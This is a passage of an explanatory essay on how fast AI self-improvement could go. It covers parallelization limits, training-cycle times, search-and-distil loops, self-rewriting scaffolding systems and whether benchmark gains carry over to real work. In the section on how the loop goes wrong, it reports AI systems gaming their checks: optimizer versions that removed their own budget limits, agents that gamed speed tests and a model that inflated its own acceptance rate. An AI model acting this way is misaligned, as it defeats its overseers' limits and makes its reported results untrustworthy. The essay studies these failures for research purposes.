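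A company could also overlap the generations. Suppose research takes 60 days and training takes 90, so doing one after the other takes 150. The company could instead train models continuously and do its research at the same time. Model A comes out on day 0 and does research while model B is training. B comes out on day 90, and the company immediately starts training model C with the methods A discovered. C comes out on day 180. The company now releases a model every 90 days instead of every 150, but A's discoveries don't reach a finished model until 180 days after A's release. Overlapping gives the company more research and more models, but it doesn't shorten the feedback loop. Some discoveries could go into a run already under way, which would help, but a new network design usually means starting again.

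### How many researchers can work at once?

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that standard models of takeoff overlook how hard it is to divide research into parts that can be done at the same time. A company that doubles its workers and machines can make twice as many products, and the second copy of a product is as useful as the first. But making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing, so more researchers speed up progress only if they can find different useful things to do at the same time and then combine the results.

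The usual growth equation allows for some duplicated work, but it still implies that a large enough workforce could make progress as fast as it liked. Trammell's example against this is a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. It couldn't do so in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers it hired, because they would have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. He therefore adds a second quantity to the equation, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers the tools and organisation that let people or AIs divide up research, such as a simulator that can test many factory layouts at once, or software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer:

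effective effort = the smaller of E and P

E is the amount of research effort available, and P is the amount the company can use at once. If a company has a million AI researchers but can find useful work for only 10,000, another million would add nothing.

The outcome depends on how quickly P grows. If P keeps up with the number of AI researchers, Trammell's model gives the same explosion as the usual equation. If P grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If P grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential progress, automation can raise the growth rate but can't make it rise indefinitely.

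Past data can't be used to distinguish these cases. Trammell thinks the ability to organise research has usually kept up with the number of human researchers, so the limit has rarely mattered in the period that the estimates of r come from. In his model, an r below 1 would still rule out an explosion, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one.

He gives two reasons why AI research can't be fully parallel. First, training runs and experiments contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones. No company could avoid this by trying every possible model at once, because even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of ten trillion possible versions. Second, a million researchers have to coordinate so that they avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and divide themselves sensibly among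 the promising directions.

AI researchers should be much better at coordination than humans. A company can start a new copy with everything the last one knew, and copies can share code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell expects this to greatly increase how many can work together, but only once. Any later increase would have to come from further research. Copies of the same model also tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Companies may eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied than any human team. Each one could also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without adding more researchers.

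Nobody has measured this limit. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently, and a fixed time to work on it. The results would show how large a group could get before extra agents began to repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools changed that size. But NanoGPT trains quickly, so a group that did well on it might still make little progress if each test took a month.

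### The earliest finish

If each full cycle has to wait for the one before, a takeoff can't take less time than the number of cycles it needs multiplied by the length of the shortest possible cycle. Six generations of models at three months each would take at least 18 months. At one month each, they would take at least six months, and if the AI could get equally far in two generations, it would need only two months. Every method of saving time in this section either shortens the cycle or reduces the number of cycles needed. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many generations a takeoff would need.

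So the minimum cycle rules out the most extreme forms of foom, such as a takeoff over a weekend, if they require even one new frontier training run of about today's length. A takeoff that fast could happen only through changes to existing models. But a takeoff lasting several months is compatible with everything Ord and Trammell have shown. Ord also warns that progress can be dangerous without an asymptote, or even acceleration. If AI made research ten times as fast and kept it at that speed, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

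He suggests that governments might require leading companies to report how long their cycles take, especially for the main training run and for the later training in which a program checks the model's answers. Measurements of how fast AI is improving can't replace these reports, because a company's progress can accelerate for a while even if each cycle takes three months and can't be shortened.

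## How can better scaffolding and a smaller policy network improve each other?

Ord doubts that an AI could improve itself much by redesigning only its scaffolding, the program around the model, because the improvements would soon run out. But better scaffolding can produce better training examples for the model, and a better-trained model makes the scaffolding more effective.

### One round of search and training

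Suppose a company uses a small language model to fix software bugs. The model is a policy network, which means it takes the bug report and the code it has read so far and gives probabilities for the next action. It might give 60% to opening a certain file, 30% to running the tests and 10% to editing a line. The scaffolding opens the file, runs the tests, has the model try to fix the same bug several times, and keeps a fix that passes the tests.

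Distillation means training a network to reproduce the outputs of a stronger or slower system. In this case the slower system is the small model together with its scaffolding. If the company trains the model on the attempts that passed, the model learns to find on its first try the kind of fix that used to take it several. The whole loop has four steps:

1. The scaffolding uses the current network to make many attempts at each task.
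2. A checker, such as a test suite, decides which attempts succeeded, and the program throws the others away.
3. The company trains the network on the successful attempts.
4. The search starts again with the better network, on harder tasks if the old ones have become easy.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) calls this kind of loop expert iteration. The paper points out that the loop's speed depends on how much better the search is than the network alone, and on how much of that advantage the network picks up in training. If the search does no better than the network, training on its examples won't improve the network.

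They tried the loop on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with stones. Their search simulated 10,000 games before each move and spent more of them on the moves that were going well. They then trained a network to predict the search's choices. Without simulating any games, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from.

Then they put the network inside the search to steer it toward promising moves. The guided search beat the plain one in 97% of games. Consulting the network made each simulation take twice as long, but a plain search given twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original plain search. Repeating the cycle from random play produced a program that beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion among Hex programs. Most of the running time went on the searches, which can be split across many computers,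 but each round still had to wait for the previous round's network.

### From Go to harder questions

DeepMind's AlphaZero, also from 2017, used the same loop to reach superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi. It started with random moves and learned only from games against itself. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs in the world, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. People who expect a foom often cite this result because the program surpassed centuries of human play so quickly. Chess suits this kind of learning, though, because a computer can simulate the game exactly and the rules determine who has won. AlphaZero could therefore run millions of experiments in simulation and check every result perfectly. It also never changed its own learning method, which people had designed.

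Its predecessor AlphaGo Zero shows how much the search contributed. DeepMind rated the full program at 5,185 Elo points and its network without search at 3,055. According to the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had proposed a similar loop for questions that have no rules to settle them. A person takes a question too hard for a single copy of an AI assistant, splits it into parts, gives each part to a copy and combines the answers. Christiano calls this step amplification. Because this process is slow, the next step, distillation, trains a new assistant to give the combined answers directly. The person then works with copies of the new assistant on harder questions.

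He wanted a way to train AI on tasks that people can't judge directly, using only steps that a person could follow. But the scheme has no equivalent of winning the game, so the new assistant learns the group's answer whether or not it is right, and a mistake in one round can carry into the next. The scheme also depends on whether hard questions can be split into easier ones, which is plausible for checking a long calculation but much less so for having an original idea.

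### Training and search can replace each other

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search better training can replace. He trained about 200 networks on Hex boards of different sizes and tested them with searches of 1 to 512 positions. On the largest board, networks trained with ten times as much computing power played equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computing power for search. This held until the search was down to a single position.

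Training more in order to search less saves compute only if the company uses the network enough. Suppose training takes as much compute as a million answers with search. Ten times as much training would take the compute of nine million more answers and save 14/15 of the compute for each answer, so it would begin to save compute overall after about 9.6 million answers. A company with a million AI researchers might need that many in a day. Jones was surprised that training and search were so easy to exchange. Search had seemed to need much less compute, he suggests, because it has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. His figure comes from one simple game, and the exchange rate could be quite different for programming or research.

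The chess program Stockfish shows how well a small network can do inside a strong search. When it lost to AlphaZero, it had no neural network and examined about 60 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined about 60,000. In 2020 its developers added a network small enough to run on an ordinary processor. A chess move changes only one or two pieces, so the program updates a small part of the network's calculation instead of repeating it all. The developers reported that, against the previous version, the new one won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost.

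They had trained the network on Stockfish's own search results, and later on positions from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that is modelled on AlphaZero and uses much larger networks than Stockfish. Stockfish has since won most of the main computer championships, often against Leela. Its network judges positions and doesn't propose moves, so it isn't strictly a policy network, but the same lesson applies to policy networks. A rougher judgement that the program can make a thousand times as often may be more useful than a better one. That works in chess because looking at one more position takes very little computation.

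### Ten cheap attempts

Suppose a small network succeeds at a task 20% of the time and costs a tenth as much per attempt as a large one. Ten attempts by the small network then cost the same as one by the large network. If the attempts are independent, all ten fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. With a perfect checker, the small network therefore produces a right answer 89% of the time, and the large network would need an 89% success rate to match that in one attempt. Stopping at the first success reduces the average to 4.5 attempts, which cost less than half as much as one attempt by the large network.

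Now suppose the checker passes 5% of wrong answers, and the program submits the first answer that passes. Each attempt has a 20% chance of being right and a 4% chance (5% of 80%) of being wrong but passing anyway, so 20 in 24 accepted answers are right, or 83%. At least one of the ten attempts passes 94% of the time, so the overall success rate is 83% of 94%, or about 78%. Most of the remaining 22% are wrong answers that passed the checker, which may be worse than no answer.

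The attempts may also fail together. In the last column of the table, the network succeeds 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the others, so its average is still 20%:

| Attempts | Perfect checker | Checker passes 5% of wrong answers | Perfect checker, half the tasks impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| 10 | 89% | 78% | 50% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 83% | 50% |

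In practice, attempts at the same task often fail together. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports a test of 30 agents built on one family of models. On 23 of the 55 tasks, more than half of the agents failed, and on at least one task all 30 did. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), making three attempts at each task more than doubled the cost and solved no additional tasks. The agent ran out of room for its working text in the same way on each attempt.

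A flawed checker does more damage as the tasks get harder. If the network succeeded only 1% of the time, the same checker would approve about five wrong answers for every right one. Training on those examples would mostly teach the network to make mistakes that the checker misses. This is a serious problem for the loop, which is supposed to move on to harder tasks as the network improves.

Slow checks can also make a larger network the better choice. If each check takes a week and the program waits for the result before trying again, the search lasts 4.5 weeks on average and sometimes ten. Ten laboratories could do all the checks in one week, but they might cost far more than the computing. A large network that succeeded 60% of the time would reach 84% with only two checks, and could easily be cheaper. A round of training would also take at least a week, however fast the network produced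 its answers, and a network trained on tasks with quick checks might not do well on tasks with slow ones.

When checks are fast and reliable, training reduces the computing power the next search needs. If the small network's success rate rises from 20% to 40%, five attempts succeed 92% of the time, slightly better than ten did before. The company can use the computing power it saves on harder tasks. It will need harder tasks because once the network succeeds nearly every time, searching adds little and the network learns little from its successful attempts.

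### What small models learn from large ones

A small network can also learn from a larger one. In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its large R1 model by trial and error, mostly on problems with checkable answers, and then trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples of R1's output. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. A model of the same size trained directly by trial and error solved 47%, and R1, which has 671 billion parameters, solved 79.8%.

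Alibaba's Qwen team found something similar later that year. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 74.4% on the same competition when a larger model guided it through its own attempts. It scored 67.6% when it learned by trial and error, which took about ten times as much computing. The competition has only 30 problems, so small differences in score mean little. But the savings in computing are large, and an automated company could use them to run many more AI researchers on the same chips.

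Distillation of this kind lets small models catch up with their teacher, but by itself it doesn't produce anything better than the teacher, so it can't drive a takeoff. For a takeoff, the best available network has to search, find answers it couldn't have given directly, and learn from them.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared several ways of improving a finished model. For each, they estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to give the same score. Most methods were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

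Some of these methods, however, take a lot of compute to run. Having a second model rate 100 candidate answers improved results on a mathematics benchmark as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute. Training a small model on a larger one's explanations was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute. It used only 2.5% as much compute as the original training run and added none per answer. Distillation can therefore retain some of the gains from search after a single round of extra training, without the extra compute that search needs for every answer.

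The multipliers come from models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 period, and often from a single kind of task, so multiplying them together would not measure progress in general ability. Davidson and colleagues derived the estimates from other papers and ran no experiments of their own. They note that many of the methods work only once a model is large enough.

### Programs that rewrite their own scaffolding

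People wrote the scaffolding in all of these examples. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) let GPT-4 rewrite the scaffolding. They started with a short program that prompts the model for several improvements to a piece of code and returns the one with the highest score. Then they ran the program on its own code. The model stayed fixed, and the checker scored each new version of the program by how well it could improve solutions to a puzzle about finding a hidden rule in partly mislabelled strings of bits.

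With GPT-4, average scores rose over the first three rounds. The researchers then tested one improved version of the program on five other tasks without adjusting it. It beat the original on all five, but the score rose only from 20.6% to 22.1% on one task and from 21.2% to 75.1% on another. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the program got worse as it rewrote itself, so a network apparently has to be good enough before it can improve its own scaffolding.

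Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to a bug-fixing agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent could rewrite its own tools and instructions, but not the model or the rule for choosing which versions to develop further. Each version was checked on real software problems with tests. After 80 rewrites, the share of problems solved had risen from 20% to 50%. That was about as good as the best open-source agent whose results others had reproduced, but short of the best commercial agents. On a second benchmark covering several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

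The improvements were fairly ordinary. The agent learned to edit a few lines instead of replacing a whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and have another model choose the best. A run took about two weeks, with two rewrites under way at a time, so each rewrite took roughly eight hours, most of it probably spent on testing. The scaffolding loop is therefore much faster than a frontier training run, but it still has a minimum cycle time, because testing a change takes longer than making it.

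Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, improves other programs instead of its own scaffolding. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator that scores each version. A language model proposes changes, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), evolving a program that searches for an answer often works better than evolving the answer itself, because the language model, which uses a lot of compute, then has to design only the search, and an ordinary computer can run it using little compute. Every proposal has to be evaluated, so the amount of testing grows in proportion to the number of proposals.

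DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Gemini models supply AlphaEvolve's proposals, so Gemini helped speed up its own training. But DeepMind would need 69 successive cuts of 1% to halve the training time.

In 2026 many researchers turned to rewriting the scaffolding, often called a "harness", around a fixed model. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², a system made by their company, Weco AI. One agent works on research tasks with a fixed budget, and another rewrites the first agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if the new agent scores higher on data it can't see while it works.

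In eight days AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' version on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. One of its main changes replaced the full record of past attempts with a short summary. On some tasks this made its prompts about 50 times shorter than the original agent's, so the same money could buy more attempts. Five of the seven came in the first half of the run, and two other runs found only two and four improvements.

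Scaffolding can improve more when there are limits on how it is rewritten. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* compared two ways of evolving the scaffolding around Gemini 3.8 Flash. One method could rewrite everything at once, while the other changed separate parts and had to pass a check each time. With unrestricted rewriting, old text piled up until the model had to process nearly four times as much text per task as with the original program. When the researchers moved both versions to the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, the restricted one solved 37.5% of tasks, while the unrestricted one solved 30% and cost more than four times as much.

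### Does a better agent make a better improver?

Progress can speed itself up only if better agents are also better at finding the next improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some evidence that they are. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent do all the rewriting, gains tapered off quickly, while agents that rewrote themselves kept improving for longer.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the improver separately. In their system, the part that writes improvements can also rewrite itself, while the model and the scoring stay fixed. They first ran it on two tasks, predicting which papers a conference would accept and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. Test scores rose from 0 to 0.71 on the first task and from 0.06 to 0.37 on the second. The original agent scored 0 on the first task only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so that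 gain looks bigger than it was. A paper-reviewing agent designed by people scored 0.63.

The researchers then froze the evolved improver and had it build a grader for a new task, scoring solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds it produced a grader that scored 0.63, while the original improver typically produced nothing that worked. The evolved version had learned to keep records of past results and notes on what to try next. But when both versions could keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, the evolved one finished at 0.64 and the original at 0.61, a difference small enough to be chance. The evolved improver therefore sped up early progress without clearly raising the final score.

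Srikanth and colleagues ran a similar test on AIDE². They put the best agent from the first half of the run in charge of the rewriting and compared it with the agent their engineers had built. After three runs of 50 rewrites each, the average scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The evolved agent seemed to reach that level in about half as many rewrites, but they consider three runs too few to show that it was faster. AIDE² had therefore become better at research tasks without clearly becoming better at improving itself.

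Few studies make this comparison. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 114 studies of self-improving systems. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, only four compared an old and a new one from the same starting point with the same budget. Of the 90 that described their systems as recursively self-improving, only 22% evaluated two or more repeats of the whole process. The published scores are therefore much better evidence that these loops produce useful agents than that the loops get better at producing them.

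### How the loop goes wrong

The loop rewards whatever passes the check, even when it doesn't do the task. In early trials of the Self-Taught Optimizer, Zelikman and colleagues put the budget limits in the part that GPT-4 could edit, and later versions of the optimizer removed those limits. Chen and colleagues describe a model that judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them while its real accuracy stayed the same. In a robotics study, one change after another passed its tests, but the robot never managed the task. Researchers can also leave gaps in the check by accident. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) found that the code released for Hyperagents leaked answers, though it isn't clear whether this affected the published scores.

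A checker can also approve a useless rewrite by chance. If 99 useless rewrites each get a score with some random error, the highest-scoring one will typically look about 2.5 standard errors better than it is, and the system will keep it and build on it. Retesting promising versions on new tasks reduces the problem, but it uses some of the computing power that the loop was meant to save.

A hidden check can help detect false speedups. Srikanth and colleagues had their agents speed up small pieces of code, then put the code into real training programs to see whether the gain remained. The original agent had gamed the speed test 55% of the time, the engineers' agent 39%, and the final agent 32%, although nobody had selected directly for less gaming. This is encouraging, but a company that trained its next network on the final agent's solutions would still have to find and remove the roughly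 one third that were false.

Training on successful attempts can also make a network's attempts less varied. Suppose a network solves each of 100 tasks 20% of the time, so ten attempts at each solve about 89 of them. After training, it solves 60 tasks half the time and can no longer solve the other 40. Its average success rate has risen from 20% to 30%, but ten attempts at each task now solve only 60. A company that measured only the first attempt would think the network had improved, even though it had become a worse starting point for the next search.

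Researchers at Tsinghua University found a similar pattern in 2025. Language models trained by trial and error on checkable problems did better than the original models on a single attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given a few hundred attempts. Learning from a stronger teacher model didn't have this drawback, because the teacher supplied methods that the small model lacked. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-rewriting system, tries to preserve variety by keeping its less successful versions, and its best agent descended from two that had scored worse than their parents. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest version instead, one bad rewrite made later progress harder.

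Finally, a fixed network limits what any scaffolding can do. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* argues that new tools and better ways of dividing up a task can let a fixed model solve more problems, but only up to a limit. The paper proposes an experiment to test this but doesn't report running it. The search-and-distil loop can raise the limit because it trains the network. None of the self-rewriting systems described here trained their networks, and Zhang and colleagues left that for future work because it takes so much computing power.

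Better scaffolding can still be useful after a better network replaces the old one. After evolving their bug-fixing agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Zhang and colleagues switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer model solved 19% of the problems with the original scaffolding and 59.5% with the scaffolding that the older model had written.

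## Do gains on tasks a computer can check carry over to the physical world?

AlphaZero, AlphaEvolve and the agents that rewrite their own scaffolding all get better at tasks a computer can score. AI research contains many such tasks, so a company could automate much of it in the same way. But the resulting AI could become superhuman at improving software and remain mediocre at work it had never had a chance to practise. The fastest takeoff stories assume that it would also be far better than people at designing drugs and running factories.

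### The Goodhart Singularity

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to get better and better at its tests while falling short outside them. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. A school that drills its pupils on past exam papers, for example, can raise their marks without teaching them much more of the subject. AI companies already do something similar. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, they commonly pay for training data that looks practically identical to a benchmark's questions.

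Reed starts from the premise that skill at most things takes practice. AI models have become good at what they could practise, so their abilities are very uneven. A model that could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam was far from able to work as a lawyer, and it kept losing at noughts and crosses. Companies now improve their models partly with training environments, which are programs where a model attempts one kind of task and gets a score. One supplier says an engineer spends about a week on each environment, which is meant to fix a single failure in the model. Reed sees no reason why this piecemeal process should produce general ability once AI does the research.

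Reed then argues that AI companies lack the data for most kinds of practice. The internet contains a huge amount of code, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Training a model on these is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples. He asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed, and thinks most other work is in that position today. He admits that this is partly a guess.

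A company might try to simulate the missing practice, but Reed argues that an AI can't tell whether it is improving at a task it doesn't yet understand. Suppose Claude 8 is testing whether a new algorithm would make Claude 9 better at running restaurants. A high score in a simulated restaurant would show only that Claude 9 can please simulated customers. Reed also thinks some of the information doesn't exist until people act, though he calls this point, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, more speculative. For example, nobody knows what customers will pay for a new dish until somebody offers it to them.

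He concludes that superintelligence in most fields will have to wait until companies have put AI to work throughout the economy or built their own factories and businesses for it to learn in. Either would take a lot of time and money.

Goodhart's law alone doesn't show that real progress would stop. Suppose a company makes 100 versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest test score. Half of the variation in scores comes from real ability, and half from tricks that help only on the test. On average, half of the winner's lead will then come from real ability, so the company still makes progress, though less than it thinks. Progress would stop only if test scores lost nearly all connection with real ability as the AI improved.

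### When software improves faster than everything else

In their growth model, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow ability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad ability, which is useful in the wider economy. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow ability feeds back into research. The loop can therefore accelerate even if broad ability hardly changes.

Let A be the efficiency of the algorithms, and let p be the percentage gain in broad ability from a 1% gain in A. Then

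growth rate of broad ability = p × growth rate of A

When the loop sustains itself, the growth rate of A rises as A rises. But p may fall, for example because broad ability needs data that better algorithms can't supply. If E is the percentage by which dA/dt, the speed of algorithmic progress, rises when A rises by 1%, then broad ability accelerates only if

E + (d ln p ÷ d ln A) > 1

Suppose E is 1.3. Each doubling of A then makes its growth rate 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as high. After ten doublings, A is growing eight times as fast as at the start. The table shows what happens to broad ability:

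| Fall in p with each doubling of A | Growth rate of broad ability after ten doublings, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| None | 8 times |
| 10% | 2.8 times |
| 19% | about the same |
| 25% | 0.45 times |

In the last row, suppose the first doubling of A raises broad ability by 10%, the second by 7.5% and the third by 5.6%. Even an unlimited number of doublings would then raise broad ability by less than 50% in total. That would be a Goodhart Singularity, with explosive progress in software and very little elsewhere.

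Cunningham and colleagues guess that a related quantity, the effect of better algorithms on AI's overall abilities, has stayed roughly constant. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by a nearly constant amount each time training compute grew by a given factor, over many orders of magnitude. But the index combines benchmark scores, so it can't show whether the gap between those scores and practical performance is growing.

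They think narrow abilities are more likely than broad ability to accelerate in the near term. AI might solve old mathematical puzzles and find new materials through computational chemistry while progress in messier fields remains slow. They suggest this gap could close if an AI optimizing only for benchmark scores discovered an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps learning while people use it.

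### Can one way of learning work everywhere?

Tom Davidson of Forethought expects some gains to carry over, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports. Knowing the law doesn't help with discovering drugs, but an efficient way of learning could work for both. If an AI could quickly pick up many different digital skills, it would probably have found such a method. It might then need only a small sample of physical tasks to confirm that the method worked there too. Davidson cites humans as evidence that such a method is possible. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed many orders of magnitude more practice.

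The comparison leaves out what the teenager already knows. By 16, she has spent about 90,000 waking hours watching objects move and moving among them. An AI would need a substitute for that experience, though video might supply part of it.

Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could even recognise a better learning method, because they would have no varied set of real problems to test it on. Past progress also gives Davidson limited support. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that AI has improved mainly through more and better data, and that it isn't clear whether models have become much better at learning from each example. This fits Epoch AI's suggestion that better data explains most software progress. Davidson is therefore predicting a break with the trend, though millions of AI researchers might still find better learning methods that people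 have missed.

Companies also buy data from outside suppliers, and their spending on it has grown to billions of dollars a year. By some guesses, around 20% of their computing power goes into generating data. "The market economy will find a way," Davidson told Transformer. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of records of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow an explosion but probably wouldn't stop it from accelerating over time.

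Money can't always buy data quickly. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for leading AI developers, told Transformer that experts are the main constraint. For example, building an environment that teaches models to resist malicious instructions hidden in a text requires people who are very good at writing such attacks, and few people are. Reed imagines that every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wears a camera and explains their work aloud. He thinks an AI company would need months of these recordings before its first attempt to use them, which would fail. He also thinks many small delays like this could stretch a takeoff by several years. If each attempt took six months and the company needed four, learning to make chips would take two years. A two-year delay is too slow for a foom in chipmaking, but it wouldn't prevent one in software.

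Deployment could give AI a huge amount of experience. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years gets 80,000 hours of experience. A million copies of an AI would get as much in five minutes, if customers let the AI's developer learn from the work. But much of that experience would be repetitive, and a decision whose results take a year to appear would still take a year to judge. Safety can also slow learning. Self-driving cars have taken decades, partly because developers can't let each new version make its mistakes on public roads.

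Silver and Sutton (*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, 2025) agree with Reed that AI needs experience, but they are more hopeful about how soon it can get it. Silver helped create AlphaZero, and Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They argue that human data is nearly exhausted as a source of progress in mathematics, coding and science, so AI will have to learn from the results of its own actions. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more using a proof checker. Silver and Sutton think today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already powerful enough to extend this approach to the wider world.

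A health assistant, for instance, could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep instead of an expert's opinion of its advice. It could also build a model of how the user's body responds, plan with that model, and correct it when the real measurements differ. But a new exercise plan takes weeks to change somebody's heart rate, whereas AlphaProof could generate proofs as fast as computers could check them. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this, and suggest that the time physical experience takes may be "a natural brake" on self-improvement. One of their examples, an AI that looks for stronger materials, gets its score from a simulator, which again raises Reed's question of how anyone would know the simulator was right.

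### Code that passes its tests

Even in programming, there is a gap between the benchmark and the job, although transfer should be easy because both take place on a computer. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes to accept into open-source projects, reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models. The fixes were for 95 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs a project's tests to see whether a fix works. Of the 296 fixes, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. They didn't know which fixes were by people and which were by AI, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones.

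METR therefore counted 68% as full marks, so a model whose fixes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the benchmark. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests wouldn't have been good enough to accept. Some were only badly written, but others broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem.

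Reed cites this gap and adds that companies can raise benchmark scores without getting more code accepted. METR's data doesn't support that, because acceptance rose as well. It seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark scores, but the standard error was 5.5. Among models that led the benchmark when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. A constant gap wouldn't stop a takeoff, so Reed's argument depends on the gap widening as AI improves, and the evidence for that is weak.

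The models were also at a disadvantage because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after comments. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so later models may do better.

Benchmarks can also underestimate AI. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests for one particular fix, and that these tests can reject other fixes that work. METR found this on only one of 27 problems it checked. But OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the tests, so if OpenAI's figure is closer to the truth, the real gap is smaller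 than 24 points.

### From simulators to real machines

Robots provide a more direct test of whether skills carry over to the physical world. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated practice. An ordinary program chose the moves, and a neural network controlled the fingers. The simulator kept changing the friction, the size of the cube and other details, so that the real world would resemble another variation. The real hand succeeded 60% of the time when the cube needed 15 turns, but only 20% of the time when it needed 26. Those rates imply about 94% to 97% reliability per turn, so small errors in moving from simulation to reality can make a long task fail.

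Drones have done better. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich trained a network by trial and error in simulation to fly a racing drone, and it won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. They had first flown the real drone and used the recordings to correct the simulator. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former champions in a knockout race in Abu Dhabi. Its designers had also trained it by trial and error, and had used data from its own sensors to work out how it flew.

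When robots learn to handle objects, simulation currently seems to work best alongside real data. Researchers from NVIDIA and several universities reported in 2025 that adding simulated examples to real ones improved the performance of a robot arm and a humanoid robot on real tasks by an average of 38%.

These results support Davidson's claim that a little real data can help a lot. But people already understood flight well enough to write a good simulator, and a race is easy to score. Reed is mainly concerned with tasks that are harder to simulate or score. Silver and Sutton observe that AI trained in simulators mastered many games but "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems in the real world.

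### From mathematics and code to other fields

If practice on checkable problems improved reasoning in general, an isolated AI company would need much less outside data. In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere tested more than 20 open models that had received extra training in reasoning. Most of those that had improved at mathematics didn't show similar gains in other fields. The researchers then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, using different methods. The gains carried over well to other fields when the model learned by trial and error, but it often got worse in those fields when it learned by imitating worked solutions.

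Another 2025 study, by researchers at the University of California San Diego and other universities, trained models by trial and error in six fields. Training in other fields readily improved the models' mathematics, coding and science, but they got much better at logic puzzles and questions about tables only when trained on those tasks. The researchers attributed this difference to the models' original training, which had included a lot of mathematics, code and science.

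Together, the studies suggest that trial and error in one field can bring out knowledge a model already has about another, but is much less effective where that knowledge is missing. This supports Davidson's argument in fields that people have written about at length, and Reed's in other fields. Both studies used models much smaller than today's best and ran every test on a computer, so they provide little evidence about physical skills.

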